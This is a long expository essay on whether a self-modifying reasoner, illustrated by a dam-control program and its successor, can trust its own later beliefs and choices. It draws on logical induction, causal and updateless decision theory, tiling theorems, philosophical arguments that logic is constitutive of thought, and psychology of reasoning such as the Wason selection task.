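Suppose an inductor, A, thinks a statement about the dam is 30 per cent likely. If A assumes that it will be more than 95 per cent sure of the statement after another year of calculation, then under that assumption it should already be at least about 95 per cent sure.

The theorem follows from a more general form of the averaging rule, in which both sides carry a weight that the inductor will be able to work out on the later day:

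1. Eₙ(φₙ · Wₙ) ≈ₙ Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) · Wₙ). The inductor replaces the truth of φₙ with its own later opinion, with Wₙ as the weight.
2. P_f(n)(φₙ) · Wₙ ≥ pₙ · Wₙ. Wherever Wₙ is not zero, the later probability is above pₙ.
3. Eₙ(φₙ · Wₙ) ≳ₙ pₙ · Eₙ(Wₙ). This follows from the first two lines.

The theorem needs the narrow margin because of self-reference. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 50 per cent". If the inductor supposes that this later probability will be 50 per cent or more, φ is false, so its present conditional probability for φ should be zero. With a sharp cut-off instead of the margin, the theorem would require that conditional probability to be at least about 50 per cent. An inductor therefore trusts its later beliefs when its information about them is slightly imprecise, but can still correct them when its information is exact.

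### How much the theorem promises

All these results hold only in the limit. A's engineers cannot use them to determine whether day 1,000 or day 1,000,000,000 is late enough to rely on, and the known bounds on the speed of convergence are poor. Being an inductor is also no evidence that a program is reliable during its working life, because the definition ignores any finite number of days. *Logical Induction* points out that an inductor remains one even if all its probabilities are set to zero on day 23. By the same reasoning, a program that outputs nonsense for its first thousand years could meet the definition, provided that it reasons well from then on.

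The known algorithm also wastes vast resources, and it does not select which questions to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. They hope engineers will be able to relate practical methods to it, as engineers already relate practical statistics to ideal probability theory.

A more basic limitation for a program that rewrites itself is that the theorem covers only the later beliefs of the same inductor, running the same procedure with more time and more published theorems. It applies if A keeps its code and thinks for longer, but A has no such guarantee if it hands control of the dam to B and B sets its probabilities by another method. A can still learn about B as it would about any other program, by finding patterns in the results.

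An inductor also accepts whatever its theorem prover proves, so if the prover's axioms include the wrong river figure, the inductor will become certain of that figure.

### Why causal decision theory does not endorse itself

A could expect B's beliefs to be accurate and still dislike how B would act on them. A would then prefer to modify B, so it would not trust B in Demski and colleagues' sense. One of the best-known theories of rational choice can lead an agent to distrust its later self in this way.

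Causal decision theory recommends the action that will cause the best results. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is almost never wrong has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains, so the causal agent takes both and nearly always finds the closed box empty.

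Suppose the agent can rewrite itself on the evening before the prediction so that it will take only the closed box. This would cause the predictor to put $1 million in that box. By the standards of causal decision theory, the rewrite is worth about $999,000, because the agent would otherwise get $1,000. The agent therefore wants to change its later self, even though that self would have accurate beliefs and apply the theory perfectly.

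Demski and colleagues regard a decision theory that recommends replacing itself as in some sense inconsistent. A defender of causal decision theory could reply that rewriting oneself and choosing a box are different acts with different effects, and that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition to act irrationally if the disposition is rewarded. This reply may save the theory as an account of which box to take, but it does not help engineers who want a program to keep its safeguards. The program will still rewrite itself, and the engineers will have to ask the same questions about the rewritten program.

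### Paying for a coin that has already landed

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent uses its prior to choose the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation, rather than the action that looks best now that it knows.

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov. Omega, a being that can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

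A causal agent refuses, since paying would lose it $10. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. If the causal agent had known about the game in advance, it would have wanted to bind itself to pay. The updateless agent pays without having bound itself, because it still judges the choice by the odds before the toss. Many people find it absurd to hand over money for a prize they know they cannot win, but the property that matters for self-trust is that the updateless agent has no reason to bind itself beforehand.

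### A simple theorem

Under UDT 1.1, Dai's later version of the theory, an agent chooses its whole policy at once, meaning what it will do in every situation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself.

Suppose one of A's policies is to rewrite its code in June so that it will open gate two in a flood. Another is to behave the same way outwardly in June without changing the code, and still open gate two in a flood. An outside observer could not tell the two apart. For any policy π, let eff(π) be the policy that produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. The proof needs one assumption, called Policy Fairness, which is that two policies with the same outward behaviour are equally good.

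1. Let π be any policy that involves self-modification.
2. By definition, eff(π) produces the same outward behaviour as π.
3. By Policy Fairness, eff(π) is exactly as good as π.
4. So for every self-modifying policy, some policy without self-modification is at least as good.

The assumption excludes worlds that reward or punish agents for how they think rather than what they do. For example, it rules out a law that shuts down every program written in a certain programming language. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because otherwise the world could punish agents for staying as they are.

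The theorem is correct but has little bearing on trust. An agent that has already settled its response to every situation has no later reasoning to rely on. Such an agent also conflicts with the Vingean principle, because it knows in advance everything it will do.

### Trusting a choice that is still to be made

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, decides what to do in each situation only when that situation arises. This is more realistic, but it creates a coordination problem. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other choice is more than two thirds likely to be red, red looks better, even though green both times is the best plan.

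Demski and colleagues proved their first theorem about this version by assuming that such problems don't arise, an assumption they called bold and unjustifiable. In their third theorem, the agent has to reason about its own later choice. Suppose A must act now and may face a flood later. One option now is to rewrite its code so that it will open gate two in a flood. The argument compares this option with leaving the code alone.

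1. *Limited Self-Modification* is the assumption that a rewrite changes exactly one response and cannot install another rewrite. By *Fine-Grained Fairness*, the rewrite is worth the same as only pretending to rewrite and then opening gate two in a flood anyway.
2. Pretending now and opening gate two later is one possible pair of actions. It can be worth no more than the best pair that leaves the code alone now.
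3. A may not know which pair is best. *Faith in Joint Argmax* is the assumption that this does not matter. If A supposes only that in a flood it will take whichever action belongs to the best pair, and chooses well now, it expects to do at least as well as the best pair would.
4. By *Action Coordination*, A is certain that the flood response in the best pair is also the response that would look best on its own.
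5. By *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*, A is certain that in a flood it will do whatever looks best on its own. Supposing this adds nothing to what A already believes, so the value in line 3 is just the value of A's best present action that leaves the code alone.

The rewrite is therefore no better than leaving the code alone and choosing well. A needs to know only that its choice in a flood will come from a certain procedure, not what that choice will be, so the theorem technically satisfies the Vingean principle.

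Demski and colleagues doubt that Faith in Joint Argmax respects the spirit of limited reasoning power. Suppose A values opening gate two in a flood at 8 and opening gate one at 6, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will miscalculate later and pick gate one. Leaving the choice until later is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6, or 7.6, so A would do better to commit now to opening gate two. Faith in Joint Argmax excludes this case because it requires A to value the later choice at 8 or more without knowing what that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

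The assumption is less strange if later thinking brings in something new. Suppose the later calculation picks gate one only for a good reason, and gate one is then worth 10. Leaving the choice open is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 10, or 8.4, so A should not fix its response. So the proof takes as a premise much of what we wanted to explain, namely why A should expect its later thinking to help more than it harms.

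The restriction to one response is just as severe. Handing the dam to B changes A's response to every situation, and B may make further changes, so the theorem does not cover A's original case. Demski and colleagues think they can loosen this restriction considerably but not remove it. An agent that learns from experience cannot find out whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

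The proof also relies on the agent having sensible expectations about its own expectations, and self-reference makes these difficult to provide. The 2013 system of Christiano and others could provide such expectations without contradiction, but no real computer could run it. The theorem shows only that A does not *strictly* prefer to modify itself. If A considers a rewrite and its current form equally good, the theorem allows it to choose either.

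The earlier theorems artificially treat self-modification as a separate class of actions that have known effects and always succeed. Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops this assumption, so the agent can believe that any action might disrupt its own computation. This is closer to A's position, since a program that opens a gate might also flood its own server room. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement. He has since lost interest in proof-based tiling results, and in 2026 he turned to modelling when one logical inductor should trust another. That question includes the case of A and B, which the self-trust theorem doesn't cover.

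### When an updateless agent would rewrite itself

Updateless decision theory removes the motives for self-modification that arise under causal decision theory, but updateless agents do not always endorse themselves. In the game with two buttons, an agent that uses UDT 1.0 and expects its other choice to be red would rewrite itself to press green both times, in effect moving towards UDT 1.1. UDT 1.1 endorses itself only in a fair world. If the dam's owners shut down any program found to reason in an updateless way, even a UDT 1.1 agent would have a motive to rewrite itself.

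Limited computing power creates a deeper difficulty. An updateless agent judges every choice by its prior, which is reasonable if the prior is reasonable. But a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything, because it has done so little computation. An updateless agent that always deferred to those probabilities would base every later choice on the beliefs it held when it knew least. If A later realised this, it might well prefer a successor that used the beliefs A held by then.

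Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses what it has learned unless it has a good reason not to, and they illustrate this with a variation on Omega's game. The coin is now biased to an unknown degree, with every degree equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. In one version, Omega decides about the $100 by considering what the agent would have done after seeing these same tosses. The agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. In the other version, Omega considers what the agent would have done after every possible series of practice tosses, weighted by how likely each was. The agent should ignore the tosses it saw and pay, as it would with a fair coin. An updateless agent behaves correctly in both versions without needing a special rule for either.

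Nobody has yet shown how to get the same behaviour when the new information comes from thinking rather than observation. One obstacle is that thinking has no clear equivalent of an observation. A's beliefs change as it calculates, so the natural substitute for "what I have seen" is a complete list of A's current probabilities. An updateless agent would need to assign a probability to a statement that gives this whole list. But on any given day an inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and the statement that lists them all is far longer than any of those, so it does not yet have a probability.

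Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified form of logical induction that extends the inductor's probabilities to these very long statements. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier combined logical induction with a version of updateless decision theory, but Demski and colleagues concede that the version was not very good, and it did not lead to a tiling theorem. They conjecture that Eisenstat's method will be enough to prove one, given some further conditions on how beliefs about short statements carry over to long ones.

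## The case that logic is necessary for any mind

The self-trust theorem for logical inductors covers only a reasoner that keeps the same procedure. Some philosophers hold that no reasoner can change its procedure completely, because a system that gave up logic altogether would no longer be thinking. If they are right, A can know something in advance about B's reasoning, as long as B thinks at all.

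A rule is constitutive of thinking if something must satisfy it to count as thinking. Philosophers who call logic constitutive make claims of very different strength. Suppose B concludes one morning that gate two is open and also that it is not open.

- **Every thought obeys logic.** Nobody can think that a gate is both open and not open, so B must have done something that only resembled thinking. Tolley (2006), in *Kant on the Nature of Logical Laws*, quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's version of this strict claim, that nothing illogical can be thought.
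- **A thinker must mostly conform to logic.** B did think it, provided that such lapses are exceptions. A system whose conclusions were all contradictory would not be a thinker.
- **Thinking is answerable to logic.** B did think it, and made a mistake. B's activity is thinking because contradictions in it count as mistakes, however many there are.

The philosopher John Searle distinguished traffic laws, which regulate an activity that could exist without them, from constitutive rules such as those of chess, which create the game. Constitutive rules can allow exceptions. Willert (2024), in *Do Logical Aliens Think?*, points out that a player who absent-mindedly moves a knight to a square it cannot reach is still playing chess. Similarly, people who make grammatical mistakes are still speaking English.

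### Kant, Frege and Davidson

Immanuel Kant called logic the science of the rules of the understanding, the mind's capacity to think. As Nunez (2024) explains in *The Formality of Kant's Logic and Consciousness of Logical Laws*, Kant distinguished the material of a thought from its form. The understanding combines material from the senses into concepts, concepts into judgements, and judgements into inferences. Logic studies only how the understanding combines this material, so its laws state what thinking is. Kant thought the understanding has to find these laws by reflecting on what its own activity must involve, rather than by observing thoughts as they occur.

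Kant's remarks support more than one of the three claims. He wrote that "I can think whatever I like, as long as I do not contradict myself", which sounds like the strict claim. By this standard, he could think of two straight lines enclosing a figure, although he held that nobody could experience such a figure. But he also taught that logic concerns how the understanding ought to proceed, not how it does. There is little point in telling people how they ought to think if they cannot think any other way.

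Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, opposed logicians who took the laws of logic to describe how human minds work. On their account, an inference that is valid today might not be valid in two thousand years. They would also have to say that one set of laws holds for us and another for beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours, which philosophers now call logical aliens. Frege said instead that such beings would show "a hitherto unknown kind of madness". He thought the laws of logic are true whatever anyone's mind is like, so they bind everyone who is trying to find out what is true.

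According to Evnine (2001, *The Universality of Logic*), Donald Davidson argued in 1975 that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires the concept of truth.

A related argument concerns how we could tell what a creature believes. *Logical Form and the Limits of Thought* (Oza, 2020) describes someone whose every judgement is a contradiction. This person looks out of the window and judges that it is and isn't raining, and that they should and shouldn't take an umbrella. They would judge the same whatever the weather, so their judgements don't depend on their evidence. Nothing they do makes sense given what they supposedly believe, and none of their judgements gives them a reason for any other. It is hard to see what would make these states beliefs about rain.

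W. V. Quine made a similar point about translation. He thought that if a translation has speakers of an unfamiliar language denying obvious logical truths, the translation is probably wrong. Philosophers call this kind of advice, to interpret others as reasoning validly where possible, the principle of charity. On its own, the principle guides how we interpret creatures we already take to be thinking, but it does not show that every thinker must reason logically.

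### A creature that can grasp a theory needs "and"

Evnine gives the most explicit argument that every rational creature must have certain logical abilities. His main opponent is Christopher Cherniak, who leaves it to psychology to discover which abilities a creature has. Evnine takes logical concepts one at a time, and his argument for each has three stages:

1. He identifies the rules most directly connected with the concept, which he calls canonical.
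2. He argues that any creature meeting a certain condition must have some concept for which those rules are canonical.
3. He uses the principle of charity to conclude that this is the concept he started with.

The canonical rules for "and" allow a reasoner to infer A from "A and B", B from "A and B", and "A and B" from A and B together.

Evnine claims only that some rules have a more direct connection with a concept than others do. He does not say that these rules define "and", which would be simpler and would make the third stage trivial, because in 1960 the logician Arthur Prior showed the danger of defining concepts by rules. Prior invented the word "tonk", with one rule that allows us to infer "A tonk B" from A, and another that allows us to infer B from "A tonk B". Together they allow us to infer anything from anything. If we could define a concept merely by laying down rules, these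 inferences would be valid by definition and we could not object to them.

The condition for "and" is that the creature can grasp theories. Evnine means only that it can have a view about some part of its world, as people could in the Stone Age. Suppose a fisherwoman has a theory of her river with three parts: the river floods every spring, the fish leave when it floods, and they return a month later. If a theory is one long statement whose parts are joined by "and", she needs the concept. But philosophers more often treat a theory as a set of statements, and to grasp a set she has to grasp its members as a unit.

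A set's members determine which set it is, so removing the claim about the fish returning would give us a different theory. To grasp this theory, then, the woman must recognise that each of the three claims is necessary to it and that together they are sufficient. She can then reason by the standard rules for "and": she can infer any of the claims from the theory, because each is necessary, and the theory from all three, because together they are sufficient.

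Evnine needs this last step because other concepts are true in exactly the same cases as "and". One example is "It is not the case that either A or B is false". Someone might understand that sentence without immediately seeing that A follows from it.

The argument may still have a gap, because the woman might treat the rules for "and" as basic to a concept for which they are not valid. For instance, she might have our concept of "or" but routinely infer "it is raining" from "it is raining or snowing". Evnine doubts that this makes sense and uses charity to rule it out. We should, if we can, interpret her concept as one for which her basic inferences are valid, and "and" is such a concept.

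One objection is that people held theories for thousands of years before anyone developed set theory. Evnine replies that they needed only the everyday idea of several things taken together, which set theory later made precise. A more serious objection is that a creature may be able to use several claims without ever considering them as a unit. For example, a program could store the three claims about the river separately and look up whichever one it needed. Evnine could say that such a program does not grasp a theory, but then grasping a theory would require more than having a view about part of the world.

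### "If", "or" and "not"

For "if", Evnine's condition is that the creature can make and understand inferences. A calculating machine could imitate acquiring one belief because of another, but the creature must also have some understanding of what it is doing. To understand an inference is to see that the conclusion depends on the premises, which requires a concept that links the two. This concept must allow the creature to infer the conclusion from the premises and the link between them, so it obeys modus ponens.

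This argument does not imply that every rational creature understands the "if" of logic textbooks, which makes "if A, then B" true whenever A is false. Evnine considers this an advantage because he assumes that normal adults are rational, and many people find the textbook version very difficult.

A creature that deliberates must grasp "or", because deliberating means choosing between alternatives, and the creature must be able to relate them so that taking one excludes the others. This holds even when someone is deciding between cake, ice cream and both, since the alternatives are cake alone, ice cream alone, and the two together. Evnine avoids the usual textbook rule that "A or B" follows from A, because experiments have found that many people reject it even after coaching.

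"Not" is the hardest case, because logicians have challenged every standard law of negation. Evnine assumes only that a statement and its negation exclude each other, and offers two arguments. The first starts from the concepts of truth and falsity, since anyone who has them can treat "it is false that A" as excluding A. The second starts from deliberation about whether to do something, which requires setting an action against its negation. He admits that both arguments are nearly circular. Davidson's argument could help. If having beliefs requires the concept of truth, as he argues, and also the concept of falsity, the first argument could start from belief alone.

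### Why the conclusion is conditional

Evnine adds two general conditions, that the creature has beliefs and that it has a single location in space. The second excludes God and the Borg of *Star Trek*, a collective being whose parts are scattered across space. He claims only that if all his conditions are necessary for rationality, every rational creature has the corresponding logical abilities. He does not try to prove that they are all necessary, because philosophers disagree about what rationality is and he thinks that a defence of one definition could easily end up assuming the answer.

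This result still makes his opponents' position harder to defend. Suppose someone imagines a rational creature that can do advanced logic but cannot infer A from "A and B". If Evnine's argument is sound, they must also accept that it cannot grasp any theory, which makes the creature much harder to believe in. According to Evnine, Cherniak never suggests that his imagined creatures lack such basic capacities.

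The conditions are demanding, however. Evnine thinks that reasonably mature human beings are almost certainly the only creatures we know of that meet them all. A machine might control a dam very well without deliberating or understanding inferences in his sense, and his argument would then not apply to it. The abilities he establishes are also modest, and he accepts that they are compatible with many non-standard logics.

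Another risk of charity is that if we always interpreted creatures so that their inferences were valid, we could hardly ever find that one had misused a logical concept. Evnine avoids this by applying charity only to inferences that are canonical for the creature's concept. But he admits that he does not know how to show, in general, that an inference is canonical for a given creature. Psychologists might find out by experiment, but he wants a conclusion that does not depend on experiments. He argues instead that it would be odd for a creature to rely, in its most basic activities, on a concept for which the necessary inferences were only secondary. This makes his conclusion plausible but does not prove it.

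### Principles that nobody can rationally doubt

Leech (2015), in *Logic and the Laws of Thought*, starts from doubt, which avoids the problem of defining rationality. She argues that nobody can rationally doubt certain logical principles, meaning that nobody can doubt them on the basis of reasons, although anyone can refuse to accept them. In her view, a good explanation is that thinking is answerable to these principles.

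She begins with an argument from the philosopher Bob Hale. We have good reason to reject the rules for "tonk", because they let us infer anything from anything, but we need other rules to work that out. Hale thinks some rules are necessary for all reasoning of this kind. Every rule of inference is a statement that, in every case, if we have premises of a certain form, we may draw a conclusion of a certain form. To work out what a rule permits, we therefore need rules for "if" and "every".

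Hale concedes that this does not quite follow. Even if we must trust some other rule whenever we doubt one, there may be no single rule that we must always trust. In the same way, everyone may love someone without there being one person whom everyone loves.

Leech fills the gap with an argument from Ian McFetridge. Suppose every rule of inference fails under some supposition. If we knew that modus ponens failed only on the supposition that rivers flow uphill, we could restrict it to other cases, and the restricted rule would never fail. But if we did not know where it failed, any supposition might be the one that made it fail, and we could not safely reason from suppositions at all. McFetridge concludes that we must believe some rules never fail.

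A sceptic might reply that we can use each rule until we find a case where it fails. But we would need another rule to recognise the failure, and that rule might be the faulty one. Deciding which rule was at fault would take more reasoning, which would depend on further rules, and so on without end.

Leech raises the same problem for Quine, who held that experience could in principle lead us to revise any belief, including our beliefs about logic. Suppose a theory of the river predicts that the lake will fall by noon, but the lake rises. We could change the theory, change our logic or doubt our measurement. To choose sensibly, we have to work out what each option would imply, which takes logic. If every conclusion we reach this way is also open to revision, we can never finish comparing the options.

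Leech's own example is the principle that not every statement is true. Suppose we doubt it, and consider how things would be if it were not true. The principle itself would then be a statement that is not true, so not every statement would be true, and the principle would be true after all. Leech acknowledges that this reasoning relies on rules for "every" and "some". She offers it to show that doubt about the principle undermines itself, not as a proof that the principle is true.

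These arguments show convincingly that nobody can use reasoning to question all of logic at once. But they do not rule out a reasoner using some of its rules to revise others, and McFetridge's argument does not identify which rules never fail.

### From doubt to the nature of thinking

Leech then considers why some principles are beyond rational doubt. One possible explanation, which she draws from Frege, is that the laws of logic are truths about absolutely everything, so no thought could be about something they do not cover. She objects that "everything is perceptible" is also about everything, yet philosophers easily doubt it. Another possible explanation is that the laws of logic could not have been false. But many philosophers think water could not have been anything other than H₂O, and people can still doubt that water is H₂O.

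Leech therefore looks for the explanation in thinking itself. In her view, thinking simply is mental activity that counts as correct or incorrect by the standards of logic, so nobody can think, or doubt, without being subject to those standards. In a dream, by contrast, a dragon can be made entirely of marshmallow and also entirely of flesh. We may find this strange when we wake up, but we don't accuse the dreamer of a mistake.

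Leech argues that a person who opted out of an activity with these standards would have to give up too much, including beliefs and the ability to act for reasons. Such a person might claim to be "schminking", which is just like thinking except that logic does not apply to it.

Leech recognises that this does not show that the standards lead to truth, since a principle we cannot avoid using might still be false. She sketches two replies in the spirit of Kant. Perhaps our minds shape the world we experience so that it must obey our logic. Or perhaps our minds admit only the parts of the world that fit our logic, in which case there may be things we can never think about correctly. Neither reply is a worked-out defence, so Leech's argument gives a reasoner better grounds for expecting its basic principles to persist than for believing that they are true.

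### How logical mistakes are possible

People contradict themselves and fall for fallacies, which is a problem for the claim that every thought obeys logic. A defender of this claim can reply that a person who makes a logical mistake only seems to be thinking. Leech's main objection is that people also correct their mistakes, often by reasoning about where they went wrong. If the faulty step was not a thought, it has no logical relation to the thoughts meant to correct it. Realising that a contradiction is false might cause the faulty step to disappear, much as a loud noise might, but the person would not have corrected it by reasoning.

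James Conant has explored a more radical way of defending the strict claim. Spinelli sets out the reasoning in a review of *The Logical Alien*, a 2020 collection of essays about Conant's work. If illogical thought is impossible, then the idea of a logical alien has no content, so we only seem to be asking a question when we ask whether such aliens are possible. According to Spinelli, this reasoning assumes that to grasp a thought, we must grasp what the world would be like if it were true and if it were false.

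Spinelli contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who distinguished nonsense from absurdity. "But or home" is nonsense and expresses no thought. "Round square" is absurd, because nothing could be both, but we understand the phrase well enough to explain why. Husserl's view fits mathematical practice better, since mathematicians often prove a statement by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. They could hardly do this if the impossible assumption had no content.

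Nunez tries to keep what is right in the strict claim while allowing for mistakes. In his view, someone who reasons illogically is using the same capacity that produces thoughts, but in a confused way. As Oza notes, Nunez still holds that illogical thinking is impossible, but he also holds that something happens at the level of thought when we fail to think. This explains how mistakes can occur and gives us something to correct. It also excludes logical aliens, because their supposed alternative to our logic would be a confusion rather than another coherent way to think.

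This answer is better than saying that the person was not using their understanding at all, but it brings the strict claim close to the claim that thinkers must mostly conform to logic. Nunez calls a contradiction a failed attempt at thought and others call it a bad thought, but all agree that a competent thinker made a mistake and can correct it.

Oza allows illogical thoughts, but argues that Leech's account allows too many. If thinking only has to be answerable to logic, the person who contradicts themselves about the rain and everything else is still a thinker. Leech could reply that such a person's activity is no longer answerable to logic. But some feature must make an activity answerable to logic, since some things, such as a cup of coffee, are not. If people who are always illogical lack this feature, thinking requires being logical to some degree, not just being answerable to logic.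 If they have it, they count as thinkers. Oza has no decisive argument against accepting such thinkers, but finds the idea counterintuitive.

Oza proposes instead that thinkers must be sensitive to logical rules. They must tend to find instances of the rules compelling, though they need not know the rules or always follow them. Someone who believes that the lake rises if it rains, and that it is raining, should feel drawn to the conclusion that the lake rises, even if they have never heard of modus ponens. A thinker can still contradict themselves through inattention or because the thoughts are too complicated, but cannot think in an obviously illogical way. Oza accepts that there may be borderline cases, since thinking does not stop at an exact number of mistakes.

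Oza compares logic to contract law rather than criminal law. A thief breaks the law but has still taken something, whereas people who fall too far short of the rules for making a contract have not made one. The comparison also allows for more than one logic, and Oza thinks different thinkers could follow different ones, as long as each included modus ponens, the principle of non-contradiction and perhaps some other principles. Leech concludes instead that there is one correct logic for thought, though she leaves open which it is.

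### Did Frege believe that logical aliens could think?

Frege wrote that we must acknowledge the basic laws of logic if we do not want to "abandon judgement altogether". Conant and David Cerbone take him to have held the strict claim. That would make his position inconsistent, because he also thought that logic tells us how we ought to think, which seems to require that we can think illogically. Other scholars believe that he regarded the aliens as thinkers, though terrible ones. Dirk Greimann, for example, points out that Frege described them as having their own laws of thought. Frege also wrote that we can suppose there are beings who reject a law of logic, but not that they are right to do so.

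Willert proposes a reading between these two. He thinks that for Frege, a thinker must be sensitive to the basic laws of logic and acknowledge their authority. Thinkers can break a law, but they accept that they have made a mistake when someone points it out. Similarly, chess players who make an illegal move are still playing chess if they take it back, but not if they see nothing wrong with it and aren't trying to cheat. On this reading, ordinary people who make mistakes are thinkers, but logical aliens are not.

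Willert uses "thinking" to mean judging, or accepting something as true. He allows that an alien might understand both "the gate is open" and "the gate is not open" without being able to judge either. Pedriali, another interpreter of Frege, thinks Frege believed that there would be nothing to understand without the laws of logic.

The text does not settle the matter. Just after the remark about abandoning judgement, Frege says he wants neither to dispute nor to endorse this opinion. Willert argues that Frege withholds support only from the claim that our nature and circumstances force us to judge. That is possible, but Frege puts both claims in the same sentence, and Willert agrees that the passage is ambiguous.

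Willert also defends the view itself. Judging aims at truth, and the basic laws of logic preserve truth, so he thinks that anyone who rejects those laws has not understood what aiming at truth means. This is a good reason not to call what the aliens do "judging", but it does not show that such beings could not exist, or could not build and run a dam.

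## The case that minds could reason by other rules

In a 1986 book, Christopher Cherniak leaves it to psychology to discover what a creature can infer. He describes each creature by a feasibility ordering, which ranks types of inference by how easily the creature performs them. According to Evnine, Cherniak accepts that a creature's ordering could be the reverse of a human's. Such a creature might do advanced logic but be unable to infer A from "A and B".

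### What a believer must be able to infer

Cherniak does set a lower limit on rationality. In *Minimal Rationality* (1981), he asks how rational a creature must be for us to predict its behaviour from its beliefs and desires, and he rejects two extreme answers. If believing something meant only being willing to assent to it, we could infer almost nothing from a creature's beliefs about what it would do. Requiring a believer to draw every consequence of its beliefs would mean there were no believers, because every belief has infinitely many consequences, too many to draw even with all the resources of the galaxy until the end of the universe.

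His own condition is that a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful given its beliefs and desires. In his example, we say that a woman believes a dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that she will drown if the dam breaks. We also say that she wants to live. If she never concludes that the dam will break, or draws any other useful conclusion, these supposed beliefs explain nothing she does. A believer must also avoid enough unsuitable actions. Otherwise a creature that behaved at random would qualify, since it would eventually do something that fitted any beliefs we attributed to it.

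This condition does not require any particular inference. In *Feasible Inferences*, Cherniak says that an agent could lack any given inference, though not all of them.

To test this, suppose that the dam program's successor, B, has derived "gate one is open and gate two is shut" but cannot easily conclude that gate one is open. B might reason indirectly that if gate one were not open, the whole statement would be false, and since the statement is true, gate one is open. In that case B can make the inference, but slowly. If B cannot reach the conclusion at all, it cannot follow much of advanced logic, because proofs constantly combine statements and take them apart again. It also becomes unclear why we should translate B's symbol as "and". Cherniak answers that two creatures can share a concept without sharing any inferences, as long as each accepts some of the valid ones and rejects some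 of the invalid ones. Evnine finds this implausibly loose, and points out that Cherniak supports it only by denying that any logical abilities are universal, which is the point in dispute.

Evnine has the stronger argument here, since nobody has described the upside-down creature in enough detail to show that it is possible. But Cherniak's more modest claim still holds. If A knows only that B has beliefs, A can expect B to make some useful inferences but cannot tell which ones B will find easy.

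### Four cards

The best-known evidence about which inferences people find easy comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show a vowel (A), a consonant, an even number (4) and an odd number (7). Participants must say which cards they would turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

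The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant, because the rule does not say what must be behind an even number. *Psychology Classics* (2012), an online introduction to the task, gives the usual results:

| Cards chosen | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| A and 4 | about 45% |
| A only | about 35% |
| A, 4 and 7 | about 7% |
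| A and 7 (correct) | about 4% |
| Other combinations | about 9% |

Wason also tried explaining to participants, with examples, that the rule does not work in reverse. According to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, very few of them gave a completely correct answer even then.

People do much better when the task has a different subject. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked participants to imagine they were police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 21, so the officer has to check the beer drinkers and the people who are under age. An article in Nautilus reports that 75 per cent solved this version.

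These results support Cherniak's view that feasibility is a matter for psychology. Nobody could have worked out from the definition of a rational creature that setting the task in a bar would help. The results also fit Evnine's view that some abilities are more basic than others. At least 91 per cent of participants turned over the A, where they needed only to see what the rule implies about a vowel. They had trouble with the 7, where they had to reason backwards from the absence of an even number.

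It is harder to say what the errors show about competence (the rules a person has), as opposed to performance (how well they apply them on a given occasion). People's success in the bar version suggests that they can reason backwards from a broken rule but fail to do so with letters and numbers. But the officer in the bar assumes that the rule is in force and looks for people who break it, whereas a participant with the cards has to find out whether the rule is true. People may instead have a special skill for catching rule-breakers that does not extend to other uses of "if".

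The participants may also be answering a different question. In 1994, the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that people treat the task as an enquiry into a general pattern, which makes their choices sensible. Suppose a pack has 1,000 cards, of which 10 have a vowel and 20 have an even number. If the rule is true, half the even cards have a vowel on the back. If letters and numbers are unrelated, only about 1 in 100 do. Turning over an even card is therefore much more informative than turning over an odd card, which will almost certainly have a consonant on the back in either case. On this interpretation, choosing A and 4 is good inductive reasoning about a pack, though it is still a mistake about four particular cards.

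Poor reading does not seem to be the main problem. *The Roles of Rule Type and Word Term in the Deductive Reasoning* (2024) compared adults with and without dyslexia on several versions of the task. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or speed after allowing for age and non-verbal reasoning ability, but they advise caution about negative results.

None of this shows that people reason by a logic that contradicts the textbook one. Those who choose the 4 have overlooked a consequence of the rule they were given, which is that a vowel behind the 7 would break it.

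### The range of possible minds

Yudkowsky argues that minds could differ far more than people do. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he considers all the minds that a trillion bits or fewer could specify. A claim that they all share some feature has about two to the power of a trillion chances to be false. He infers that for any argument, however convincing we find it, some possible mind would reject it.

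The large number of possible minds does not by itself show that some of them reason by other rules. The claim that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor covers infinitely many numbers and has no exceptions. Similarly, if a system must satisfy some law of logic to count as a mind, then considering more systems will not turn up a mind that violates that law.

Yudkowsky's second argument is better because it describes how to build an exception. Suppose that a transistor in some mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts a certain argument. An engineer could add a mechanism that changes the output to −3 volts at that moment. Physics allows this, so whether a mind accepts an argument depends on how the mind works as well as on the argument.

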